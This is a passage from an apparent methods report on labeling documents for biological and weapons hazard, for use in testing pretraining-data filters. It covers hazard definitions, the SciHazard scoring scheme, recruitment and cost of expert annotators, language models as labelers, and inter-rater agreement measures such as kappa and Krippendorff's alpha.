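The survey is an imperfect test of the lists, because only about 16% of the invited scientists took part and it defined "dual use" much more broadly than DURC does, as any research that someone could misapply. The committee's own example is harder to dismiss. A published analysis of a terrorist attack on the food supply fits none of the seven categories, because the work did not involve modifying a microbe.

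Even a definition based on a list can be misapplied. A quarter of the respondents reported having worked with select agents, while the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of US life scientists could legally do so at the time. Some of the gap comes from respondents who had worked with the agents in the past, but the committee also suspected that some respondents didn't know what was on the list, because the questionnaire defined the term without reproducing it. A codebook can reduce this problem by including the list.

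A policy can also omit a fixed list of agents. In July 2026 the US government replaced the 2024 policy with one that potentially covers any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favors tighter oversight, warns in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, that the new rules could be too lax or too strict. Annotators with a codebook that broad would be similarly unsure how strictly to judge each document.

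### Information hazards of concern

Atanda and colleagues needed a definition for RAND's biosecurity work, which includes subjects such as AI in biology and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and they found the federal rules too closely tied to select agents. They start from the information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because almost any information could do harm somehow, they define a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern". It keeps the DURC standard that the information could be used to cause serious harm with little or no modification, but it isn't limited to listed agents. Their definition also leaves out products and equipment, which makes it better suited to labeling documents.

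Their procedure consists of two forms. Before a project starts, its leader answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it is likely to produce an information hazard. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the leader describes the information, the possible harm, who could exploit it and how severe the result would be. Later, the team scores the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid converts the averaged scores into a risk group. A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into the intermediate group, where the recommendation is to go ahead but leave the hazardous parts, such as the methods, out of the publication.

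Much of this carries over to a codebook, especially the requirement to name the harm and the person who might cause it. Two features carry over less well. The grid puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same lowest class, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. Many documents about weapons would fall into that class, and Atanda and colleagues warn that such grids are weakest for unlikely but grave events. The reviewers also weigh the benefits of publication, but it is better to leave these out of ground-truth labels, since the developer already accounts for them when choosing the filter's threshold.

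The RAND team refined its questions with a tabletop exercise and dry runs on real projects. It reports no figures on whether two reviewers give the same project the same score.

### Scoring harm in parts

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, do report such figures. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who built WMDP.) SciHazard is a set of 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless science questions for testing language models, and the researchers wanted to measure how harmful a model's answers are. In a pilot study, experts who gave each answer one overall score disagreed a great deal. The team suspected that they weighed two things differently: how workable an answer was and how bad its consequences could be. It therefore scored four parts separately:

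- Severity of the question, H, from 1 to 5
- Whether the model answered, R, which is 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal
- Executability, E, from 1 (critical steps almost entirely missing) to 4 (a nearly complete and feasible procedure)
- Net-new risk, N, from 1 (common knowledge) to 4 (extremely hard to find in open sources)

The final score is

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

An answer with E = 3 and N = 1 to a question of severity 4 scores 4 × 1 × 4/8 = 2, and a refusal always scores 0.

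Each question's severity level depends on two ratings. The first places the substance or subject in one of four tiers according to how strictly existing law controls it. The second places the question's purpose on a four-step scale from defensive to openly weapons-related. A fixed table converts the two ratings into a severity level, and a defensive purpose always gives the lowest level, however strictly the substance is controlled. Three language models applied these rules and chose the level by majority vote. On 360 questions, their choice matched the human experts' level about 91% of the time and was never more than one level off.

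Executability and net-new risk take more steps to score. For executability, a model writes a checklist of ten things a working procedure would need, then checks the answer against it. Some items are "blockers", and an answer that fails one can't get a high score, however detailed the rest is. For net-new risk, the model extracts up to ten technical claims, searches the web for each, and rates how easy it is to find and how hard it would be to assemble from scattered sources.

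To test the scheme, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field independently scored each of 173 answers by hand. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured how well they agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| What the experts scored | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| One overall score for harm | 0.568 |
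| Final score calculated from the parts | 0.832 |

The experts agreed less on the overall score than on its parts, even though they gave it last, after analyzing each answer in detail. This is the best evidence here for breaking "hazardous" into smaller questions. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions for the parts describe what an answer at each level looks like, while those for the overall score run from "negligible harm" to "extremely high harm" with no further explanation. The experts might have agreed more on a carefully described overall scale.

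The 0.832 also probably overstates how much the experts agreed. The formula multiplies each expert's result by the severity of the question, and the three experts presumably shared one severity level for each question. If so, the shared levels account for some of the agreement.

The team then compared its automated scores with the experts' using quadratic weighted kappa, another chance-corrected measure for ordered scales, which penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. The automated final score reached 0.774, while the best of four rival methods reached 0.407 with the same judging model. But the experts' final scores were calculated with SciHazard's own formula, which put rivals with other formulas at a disadvantage. The results for the separate parts avoid this problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the full procedure reached 0.764 on executability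 and 0.722 on net-new risk, compared with 0.548 and 0.397 when the same model gave a score directly.

For net-new risk, web search alone raised the match with experts from 0.397 to 0.608, more than the checklist-like breakdown did (0.524). For executability, the breakdown helped more. Human annotators who label by uplift will probably need time to search as well. In this study, each answer took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate and 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review, about 2.7 hours in total. At that rate, 1,000 documents would take about 2,700 hours. The experts also had to write an action guide of at least 200 words from each harmful answer. A codebook for training data should leave out this step because it creates new hazardous text.

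### From answers to training documents

SciHazard's method is for judging questions and answers, and no one has validated it on training documents. A web page doesn't come with a question, so it has no stated purpose to rate on the severity scale and no target to write a checklist for. The codebook would have to specify the harms in advance, and an annotator might have to check a page against several of them.

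Net-new risk is even harder to transfer to training documents. It compares an answer with what is on the public web, where most pretraining data comes from, so taken literally it would give almost every page a low score. The useful test for a training document is whether a model that learned from it could tell the stated person something they would not easily have found alone. An obscure page can meet that test even though it is public.

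A model can also combine what it has learned from many pages. The SciHazard scheme accounts for this within one answer by rating how hard it would be to put scattered sources together. An annotator who reads one document at a time cannot rate what that document would add to the other 400 million.

Li, Xiong and colleagues say real harm requires both executability and net-new risk, but their formula adds the two scores. A complete procedure that everybody knows (E = 4, N = 1) and a novel idea with no workable steps (E = 1, N = 4) therefore both get 5/8 of the maximum for their severity level. Multiplying the scores instead (E × N / 16) would give both only a quarter. If a codebook has labelers record the component scores as well as the final label, the developer can change the formula later without anyone rereading the documents.

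### One line or several levels

A filter either removes a document or keeps it, which makes a yes-or-no label seem natural. An ordered scale gives more information. Suppose a test set has 500 hazardous documents, as before, and the filter removes 450 of them. Labels on three levels might show this:

| Level | Documents | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least hazardous) | 400 | 380 | 95% |
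| 2 | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| 3 (most hazardous) | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% |

Yes-or-no labels would not show whether a filter misses most of the worst documents. A developer can merge severity levels into a yes-or-no label later, but splitting a yes-or-no label into levels means going back to the annotators. Each added level gives annotators one more boundary to disagree about, so three or four levels, each with a concrete description, are probably enough. The cybersecurity benchmark CyberDualEval, for example, uses a four-level weaponization scale.

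### Document, passage or token

A 12,000-word review article might contain one hazardous paragraph of 150 words. If the codebook labels whole documents by their main subject, the article is labeled harmless and the paragraph goes into the training data. If any hazardous passage makes the whole document hazardous, the developer loses all 12,000 words. Annotators can avoid this dilemma by marking the paragraph itself. The article then counts as hazardous for a filter that removes whole documents, while a filter that cuts passages can remove only the paragraph. The RAND framework similarly allows a project to publish without its methods.

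Recall also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose one manual contains 60 hazardous paragraphs and 40 review articles contain one each. A filter that removes the manual and 10 of the articles catches 11 of 41 documents (27%) but 70 of 100 paragraphs (70%). Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a reported recall unless the developer names the unit.

Token-level filters, such as the one Rathi and Radford studied, need even finer labels. Experts can't sensibly judge single words, since no word in "leave the jar in the shade for a week" is hazardous by itself. They can instead mark where a hazardous passage begins and ends, and every token inside gets the label, including a few harmless ones. They should still see the whole document, because the name of the substance may appear only in the title.

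### Context and doubt

Codebooks also have to specify whether labelers should consider facts outside the text, such as a document's public availability and age. Public availability matters under an uplift definition, but labelers shouldn't assume that a published document is harmless. Atanda and colleagues note that al-Qaeda's anthrax program drew on articles from mainstream scientific journals, though the planned attack never happened. Age is also a poor guide, because an old paper may describe either an obsolete method or a simple one that needs little equipment.

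Missing steps are harder to judge. SciHazard rightly lowers an answer's score when a critical step is missing, because the person asking has only that answer. A model in training may learn the step from another document, so a codebook for training data should be slower to label a document harmless because of a gap. Errors call for the same caution only up to a point, because RAND's definition of an information hazard requires true information, and a procedure that can't work doesn't meet it. Annotators can easily overlook such errors. Li, Xiong and colleagues altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would fail. When Qwen 3.5 gave each answer one overall score, the alterations lowered it by only 1.6% on average, compared with 27% when the same model used their scoring scheme. It is safest for annotators to record availability, date and missing steps in separate fields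 next to the label.

Experts will remain unsure about some documents, and forcing them to answer yes or no adds noise to the labels. The RAND forms accept "maybe" and, for some questions, "I don't know", while the SciHazard rules assign ambiguous cases to the higher level. An "uncertain" label preserves more information, provided that the annotator also notes whether the text is ambiguous or the subject is outside their expertise. Suppose a filter removes 450 of the 500 hazardous documents and 30 of another 60 marked uncertain. Recall is 450/500 = 90% if the uncertain documents count as harmless and 480/560 = 86% if they count as hazardous. A developer can publish both numbers. Dropping the 60 documents from the test set would leave only the 90% figure, which is measured on the documents that were easiest to label.

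## Who labels the documents

Annotators need laboratory knowledge of the subfield to tell whether a procedure in a document would work. To judge whether it would help someone do harm, they need to know how people have tried to misuse science, what those people found easily and where they got stuck. They also need practice with the codebook, because experts who haven't practiced with it label by their own standards. One person seldom has all three qualifications.

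A scientist can know a microbe thoroughly without having thought about its misuse. The paper *Dual-Use Quickscan* warns that life scientists still need to be more aware of dual use. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that when Resnik and colleagues surveyed life-science journals, one editor had reviewed dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Security analysts tend to have the opposite gap. They may know which groups sought weapons and why those groups failed, but not notice that a published method lacks a critical step.

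Review boards for dangerous research mix professions. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo draw on their time on the federal boards that reviewed work expected to produce more dangerous pandemic pathogens in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (2025). Those boards included a bioethicist. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends training reviewers on past controversies and sending contentious cases to a national panel.

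A developer can combine labelers from different professions more easily if the codebook breaks "hazardous" into narrower questions. A virologist can answer whether the steps in a document would work, and a misuse specialist can answer whether they would help the person the codebook describes, so neither has to guess about the other's subject.

### Recruiting expert readers

The closest published model for sourcing experts is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 prompts that tests which biology questions language models refuse. The prompts were written by 15 experts, all of whom had PhDs and worked in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity. The experts sorted the prompts into three risk sets, and *BioTIER* recommends keeping the knowledge in the highest-risk set out of training data, so their judgments were close to those a filter's test set needs.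 Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if there was consensus. Requiring consensus works for a benchmark, which can leave out disputed questions, but a test set meant to represent the web has to keep its disputed documents.

To label a test set covering all four kinds of weapon, a developer needs several experts in each field and, for biology, in each major subfield. A virologist can judge a text on reactor fuel no better than any other educated reader. Doctoral candidates can enlarge the pool. In the SciHazard study, Li, Xiong and colleagues matched each answer with three candidates from the same specialty.

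A developer first checks each labeler's identity, qualifications, employer and affiliations, because labelers will see a great deal of hazardous text in one place. They don't need a security clearance, a government's permission to see classified information, to read documents that anyone can download. A clearance does show that a government has investigated the person, but requiring one shrinks an already small pool and excludes most foreign scientists. In nuclear subjects a clearance can even make labeling harder, since holders may not be free to confirm that a public document contains classified information.

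Experts should be paid by the hour. An expert who earns a fixed fee per document can earn more per hour by skimming, and one who skims will usually label a document harmless if only one paragraph is hazardous.

Many experts also have a stake in the labels. A virologist may hesitate to call a colleague's ordinary method hazardous, especially since a US executive order of May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain experiments that make a microbe more harmful. Delarosa and colleagues describe how the order relies on research institutions to identify and report such work among their own projects. A biosecurity consultant, by contrast, may have an incentive to find hazards everywhere. Ties between experts are also hard to avoid in a field this small. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of a study by biodefense specialists,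 discloses that its author has worked with several of them for over 15 years.

The developer can hide authors' names and institutions, bar experts from labeling their own or close collaborators' papers, and compare how often each expert chooses "hazardous". The developer's own staff have a conflict too, because the filter's measured recall rises each time they label a hazardous document harmless after the filter missed it. Annotators therefore shouldn't know which documents the filter removed. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), three researchers followed this rule on a harmless subject, checking a language model's sorting of abstracts without seeing the model's answers.

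Candidates then take a qualification test on documents whose labels a panel has already agreed on. A short test does not separate strong candidates from weak ones well. With 20 documents and a pass mark of 18, a candidate who labels 95% of documents correctly passes 92% of the time, but one who labels 80% correctly still passes 21% of the time. With 50 documents and a pass mark of 45, the stronger candidate passes 96% of the time and the weaker one 5%. At six minutes a document, the longer test takes five hours, and the developer should pay candidates for that time.

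Passing a screening test shows that a candidate can handle clear cases. In a calibration round, everyone labels the same batch, perhaps 50 documents, and discusses the differences. Some are simple mistakes, but when a difference shows that the codebook is ambiguous, the coordinator rewrites the rule and runs another round. Once agreement stops improving, the codebook should stay fixed, because a later change means rereading every document it affects. *CODA-19* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) updated its guidelines daily while crowd workers labeled parts of biomedical abstracts, but the project lasted ten days and its categories were simple.

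Annotators also need checking after they start. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, repeated the CODA-19 task and posted abstracts in batches of 50. A researcher labeled ten abstracts in each batch and computed every worker's accuracy on those ten, how often the worker agreed with the majority, and how often the worker chose a rare label. The team reviewed the outliers' labels before removing anyone. With hazardous documents, low agreement with the majority needs especially careful review, because a specialist who recognizes a danger that the others miss will also have low agreement.

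Some of the reading is disturbing. Documents about weapons include accounts of attacks and instructions written by people who wanted to kill. Biomedical abstracts can contain explicit medical detail, so He et al. admitted only workers who had agreed to see adult content. Experts should know about such material before they sign up, work limited hours, have access to counseling and be free to skip a document without losing pay. The coordinator has to pass skipped documents to another reader, since dropping them would remove some of the worst material from the test set.

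### What the reading costs

Having three experts read each of 10,000 documents, at six minutes per reading, would take 180,000 minutes, or 3,000 hours. Fifteen experts would each spend 200 hours, or ten weeks at half time. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reading would cost $300,000, or $30 a document, not including training, calibration or adjudication.

In six minutes, a reader can get through 1,500 words at 250 words a minute, the speed Huang and colleagues assumed when they set pay, with no time left to look anything up. At the SciHazard experts' pace of about 2.7 hours an answer, labeling the 10,000 documents would take about 27,000 hours.

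| Design for 10,000 documents | Expert hours | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers, six minutes each | 3,000 | Long documents get a hurried reading |
| Two readers, and a third where they disagree (20% of documents) | 2,200 | No record of whether a third expert would have dissented from the first two |
| One reader, six minutes | 1,000 | Nobody catches the reader's mistakes |
| Three readers, two-minute excerpts | 1,000 | Hazardous passages outside the excerpt |

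The two-reader design, in which a third expert reads only the documents the first two disagree on, is the best value. With yes-or-no labels and a majority vote, it gives the same final labels as three readers throughout, because a third reader can't change the result once two have agreed. The saving depends on how often the first two disagree. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, pairs of researchers agreed on 96% of 300 abstracts, and rereading settled 11 of the 12 disagreements, but they were only deciding whether an abstract was about biology. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* describes a harder task, in which three biodefense professionals judged 22 virus papers and split on seven. If each gave a yes or a no, two of them disagreed on about a fifth of the papers on average, which is the rate in the table.

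Having one expert label each document takes less expert time than having three, but it produces more wrong labels. Suppose every reader labels 90% of documents correctly and makes mistakes independently. One reader then gets 1,000 of 10,000 labels wrong, while a majority of three gets 280 wrong. Extra readers help much less on borderline text, where if each has only a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. Real experts will also share some mistakes, because they trained together or read the same handbook, so a majority vote will correct fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

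Annotators who see only a short excerpt may miss the hazardous part of a document. If a 3,000-word document has one hazardous paragraph that is equally likely to be anywhere, an annotator who reads only the first 500 words will miss it about five times in six. A classifier could pick out the most suspicious passage for annotators to read, but they would never see the passages it overlooked. If that classifier resembles the filter being tested, the two will tend to miss the same passages, and the filter's measured recall will be too high.

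### Lay annotators

Crowd workers cost far less than experts. Huang and colleagues recruited 248 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and in ten days they labeled 10,966 abstracts from a collection of coronavirus research. To qualify, workers watched a five-minute video and completed a tutorial. They then marked each fragment of an abstract as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Nine workers labeled each abstract, and the researchers used the majority label. Each abstract cost $3.21, about a tenth of the $30 assumed above for three expert readings.

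Two experts labeled 129 of the abstracts to check the crowd's labels. The crowd's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa (another chance-corrected score), was 0.741 for one expert and 0.745 for the other. The experts' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.788.

This result is weak support for using lay workers to judge hazards. One of the two experts was a physician with a doctorate in genetics and the other was a computer scientist, so their close agreement suggests that the task took little knowledge of biology. Phrases such as "we aimed to" and "we found" usually reveal which part of an abstract a fragment belongs to, even to a reader who doesn't understand the experiment. No such phrases identify a hazardous document. A labeler has to judge whether its procedure would work and whether the reader could easily have found it elsewhere, which requires facts from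 outside the document.

Even on this easy task, labelers often disagreed about "purpose," a category that made up about 5% of the fragments in the project's test data. When the crowd labeled a fragment "purpose," the computer scientist agreed 70% of the time but the biomedical expert only 43%. The biomedical expert agreed with 42% of the computer scientist's "purpose" labels. Hazardous documents are also rare, so an overall score can be good even when the labels for them are poor.

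He and colleagues later gave the same task to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, using papers published after the model's training data ended. It labeled 83.6% of the fragments correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best combination of crowd labels. The best of eight ways of combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's reached 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. He and colleagues chose the task partly because it was easier than work that only experts can do.

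### Models as annotators

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used language models to label potentially hazardous science on a larger scale. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They kept the 2,361 (4.5%) that matched a search for listed agents, techniques and policy terms.

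GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these abstracts from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), three covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, and five were the researchers' own, such as whether the text gives quantitative detail. The model scored each abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 abstracts whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

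Across the three runs, GPT-4.1's agreement with itself ranged from an alpha of 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones, and nine criteria fell below 0.67. The two lowest alphas were for the researchers' own criteria. The paper also names some criteria inconsistently. The fourth, for example, is called altered host range in the chart of scores and enhanced transmissibility in the table of alphas, so readers can't be sure how reliable the flags for either one are.

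A high alpha here would show only that the model scores consistently, since a model that makes the same mistake in every run would also get a high alpha. On the screened abstracts, the average score across all criteria was 1.162 from GPT-4.1 and 0.19 from gpt-oss-120b, so the cutoff of 3 would probably have flagged far fewer abstracts with gpt-oss-120b. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human check, so nobody can tell which model was more accurate.

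In the two control groups, the average score was 0.020 for 500 bioRxiv papers without the keywords and 0.001 for 500 papers from a server mostly for other sciences. The models can evidently distinguish suspicious-looking biology from everything else, but that is much easier than distinguishing a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one. The researchers scored only titles and abstracts, though the details that matter most for misuse are usually in the methods section.

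Li, Xiong and colleagues compared models with experts on questions and answers rather than documents, and found that agreement depended heavily on the task. On the severity levels, where written rules left little room for judgment, the three models reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.96 with the experts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each answer one overall harm score, it reached only 0.147, compared with 0.774 for the step-by-step procedure, though the comparison was biased toward that procedure.

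Models can also respond to the wrong features of a text. When the SciHazard team added safety warnings to harmful answers without changing the content, scores from StrongReject, an existing method, fell by an average of 54%. Web pages with dangerous instructions often carry such warnings.

Experts' labels can also be a weak standard for judging a model. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who assessed 24 papers on microbes and cancer agreed with an alpha of only 0.34 on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added a model's answers to the experts' and checked whether agreement fell. Because these experts often disagreed with each other, a model could pass the test while disagreeing with them just as often.

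In an earlier project, *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (2019), Caswell, Ting and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 272 abstracts that a single specialist had labeled as dual use research of concern (DURC), potential DURC or neither. The best classifiers detected about 90% of the abstracts labeled DURC or potential DURC. That figure measures agreement with one specialist, and because no second specialist labeled the abstracts, nobody knows how often another would have chosen the same labels.

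A model may also refuse to label a document, and it is most likely to refuse the most hazardous ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues sent refusals and tied votes to human experts. A model's behavior can also change from month to month. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again in July, and found that the share of dangerous prompts refused rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell by 15 for GPT-5.5. They measured refusals to answer questions, not to label text, but the changes are a reason to record the exact model version and date with every label, and to use a model whose weights the developer holds.

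### Dividing the work

Models and keyword searches can sort documents by topic and do lookups. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) began with about 20,100 papers that mentioned "gain of function" and used a series of machine and human evaluations to narrow them to 145 that seemed dangerous. Over 73% of the initial papers concerned mutations in human genes and involved no microbe, so reading them closely would have wasted the specialists' time. But searching for the phrase missed most of the relevant work. The team also documented 62 papers in which researchers gave a microbe a new harmful function, and only 12 used the phrase in the title or abstract.

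Experts have to read some of the documents that the software rules out. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, 95% of the abstracts that a model classified as biology were biology, but so were 11% of those it classified as something else.

Models can also be used to check an expert's labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), an expert classified laboratory tests, then reviewed the models' answers and reasoning where their answers differed from the expert's. The expert decided that the models were right in one case and rejected their answer in another. An expert who sees the model's label before choosing one may simply accept it, and the developer would then be counting the model's label twice.

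Cheap labels are less risky for training a filter than for testing it. Rathi and Radford found that token-level classifiers performed well when trained on low-quality labels, but document-level classifiers did not. Mistakes in the test set are worse because they directly distort the reported recall. Experts should therefore write the codebook, decide borderline cases and assign the final label to every document that counts as hazardous in the test set. They also have to check a random sample of the documents that a model has cleared.

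Suppose models sort the 10,000 documents into 8,000 that look harmless and 2,000 that look hazardous or doubtful. Three experts read each of the 2,000, which takes 600 hours, and a random 1,000 of the others, which takes another 300. The total is 900 hours, compared with 3,000 for reading all 10,000. Among the 2,000, the experts find 500 hazardous documents, of which the filter removed 450, so recall appears to be 90%. Among the random 1,000, they find five more, of which the filter removed two. Scaled up to all 8,000, that is 40 hazardous documents with 16 removed, which lowers the estimate of recall to 466/540, or 86%. Five documents are too few for a precise correction, but without the random sample the developer would have reported 90%.

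## Disagreement between experts on borderline text

Three experts who read the same document will sometimes label it differently, but a developer needs one label to calculate recall. Adjudication turns the conflicting labels into one. To choose a sensible adjudication procedure, the developer has to know how often the experts disagree and why. Counting how often they agree is misleading on its own.

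### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of documents to which two experts give the same label. Suppose two experts label two invented samples, one with hardly any hazardous documents and one in which about half the documents are hazardous:

| | Mostly harmless sample | Mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts choose "hazardous" | 4 | 44 |
| Only the first expert does | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second expert does | 6 | 6 |
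| Both choose "harmless" | 984 | 44 |
| Total documents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Raw agreement | 98.8% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 98.0% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The two experts agreed on 98.8% of the first sample, but almost all of that agreement came from documents that neither marked as hazardous. Of the 16 documents that at least one expert marked as hazardous, both marked only four. In the mixed sample, they agreed on 44 of 56 such documents, although raw agreement was lower than in the first sample.

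Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two experts would reach by chance, if each used the labels as often as they really did but assigned them at random. With p₀ for raw agreement and pₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the first sample, each expert marks 1% of documents as hazardous. By chance, they would both choose "hazardous" for 0.01 × 0.01 of the documents and "harmless" for 0.99 × 0.99, a total of 98.02%. Kappa is therefore (0.988 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.39.

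Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two experts and yes-or-no labels, this becomes

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁)

where n is the number of labels (two per document), n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "harmless" and "hazardous" labels, and d is the number of documents on which the experts disagree. The first sample gives 1 − (1,999 × 12) / (1,980 × 20) = 0.39. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a smaller case in which two observers match on six items out of ten. Alpha is only 0.095, because 14 of the 20 labels belong to the same category and chance alone would produce nearly as many matches.

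Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here, but alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of experts and can be calculated when some labels are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also count a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 more heavily than one between levels 1 and 2. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same labels give an alpha of 0.743 when the categories are treated as unordered and 0.815 when they are treated as ranks. An alpha for a scale with several hazard levels is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which version was used.

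*Steps toward developing an algorithm to facilitate recognition of translational science* (Martin, Saelens and colleagues, 2026) used a "free-marginal" version of kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels, regardless of how often the readers chose each one. That is reasonable if both labels are common, but on the mostly harmless sample it gives (0.988 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.98, a nearly perfect score for two experts who seldom agreed on which documents were hazardous.

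*A professionally developed visual coding framework for affective video analysis* also shows a gap between raw and corrected agreement. Raters described visual features of 48 videos, such as contrast and depth of field. Pairs of raters agreed 58% of the time on average, but the average alpha was only 0.255. The gap was especially wide for features where the answers were concentrated in few categories.

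A developer has to calculate agreement from the experts' independent labels, before any discussion or adjudication. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), pairs of trained annotators classified 824 research papers and agreed on 89.8% of them (kappa 0.867) before a third reviewer settled the conflicts. The paper also reports a kappa of 1.00 for some free-text fields, but warns that this reflects wording the annotators had settled on together. All 32 annotators had scored at least 95% on a calibration test, yet the pairs still disagreed on about a tenth of the papers.

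The choice of documents also affects the agreement score. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, used two annotators to check 250 model answers spread across four predicted levels of harmful detail. A random sample would have contained mostly the common kinds of answer and given little information about agreement on the rest. But a score from a sample balanced in this way doesn't describe agreement on ordinary text, and a small number of borderline cases gives an imprecise score. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people judged the outputs of AI agents that operate phones. The 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.57 to 0.91 on 40 borderline cases, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 on 158 representative ones.

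### The customary cut-offs

Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha, 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones, are conventions, though researchers often treat them as pass marks. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to an observation Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He found that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Scoring a filter is a different use of labels, so his observation doesn't show that 0.80 is enough for it, or that 0.75 is too little.

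Descriptions of the same score also vary. An alpha of 0.70 is "acceptable" in *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* and "low" in *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance*. On the scale Martin and colleagues applied to their kappas, 0.61 and 0.70 would both be "substantial", but Krippendorff would not accept 0.61 even for tentative conclusions.

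Reidsma and Carletta's main objection is that one number can't show what kind of disagreement the experts had. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a person's mistakes. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the simulated person made random mistakes, the network learned to ignore them and scored higher on the correct labels than on the corrupted ones. When the person overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower values of kappa it scored higher on the corrupted labels than on the correct ones. If the features were only weakly related to the labels, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

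Agreement between experts doesn't show that their labels are right, and GPT-4.1's agreement with itself doesn't either. If every virologist on a panel marked a paper as hazardous whenever it named a listed virus, their alpha could be 0.9, and a keyword filter built on the same list would score very well against their labels, whether or not those labels were right.

### Eighteen reviewers and four projects

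Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) measured how much experienced reviewers disagree about biological risk in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They recruited 18 people who had reviewed potential dual-use research of concern (DURC) and 49 synthetic biology students. The four projects they assessed came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living things. The teams used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops, expanded the genetic code to allow new kinds of protein, made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, a hallucinogen under study as a psychiatric treatment.

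Each participant could review up to four projects, and each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews and 27 to 30 student reviews. Participants read 4 to 8 pages of background and worked through questions adapted from the US government's guide for institutions that review DURC. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and considered eight measures for managing it, such as more training, closer monitoring or stopping the project.

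On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings spanned four points of the five-point scale. Experts gave lower ratings than students on average (2.32 versus 2.93), but their ratings varied no less. The study found no sign that experience brings reviewers closer together, though with so few experts per project it could have missed a moderate difference in spread. Before the reviews, Greene and colleagues asked what share of current synthetic biology research could be DURC, and the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

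The reviewers gave the fungus project the lowest average risk rating. iGEM's organizers regard that project as a near miss and introduced new rules after it, but the reviewers saw neither that assessment nor the rules. Nobody knows the correct rating, so the reviewers may have been mistaken or the organizers may have overreacted.

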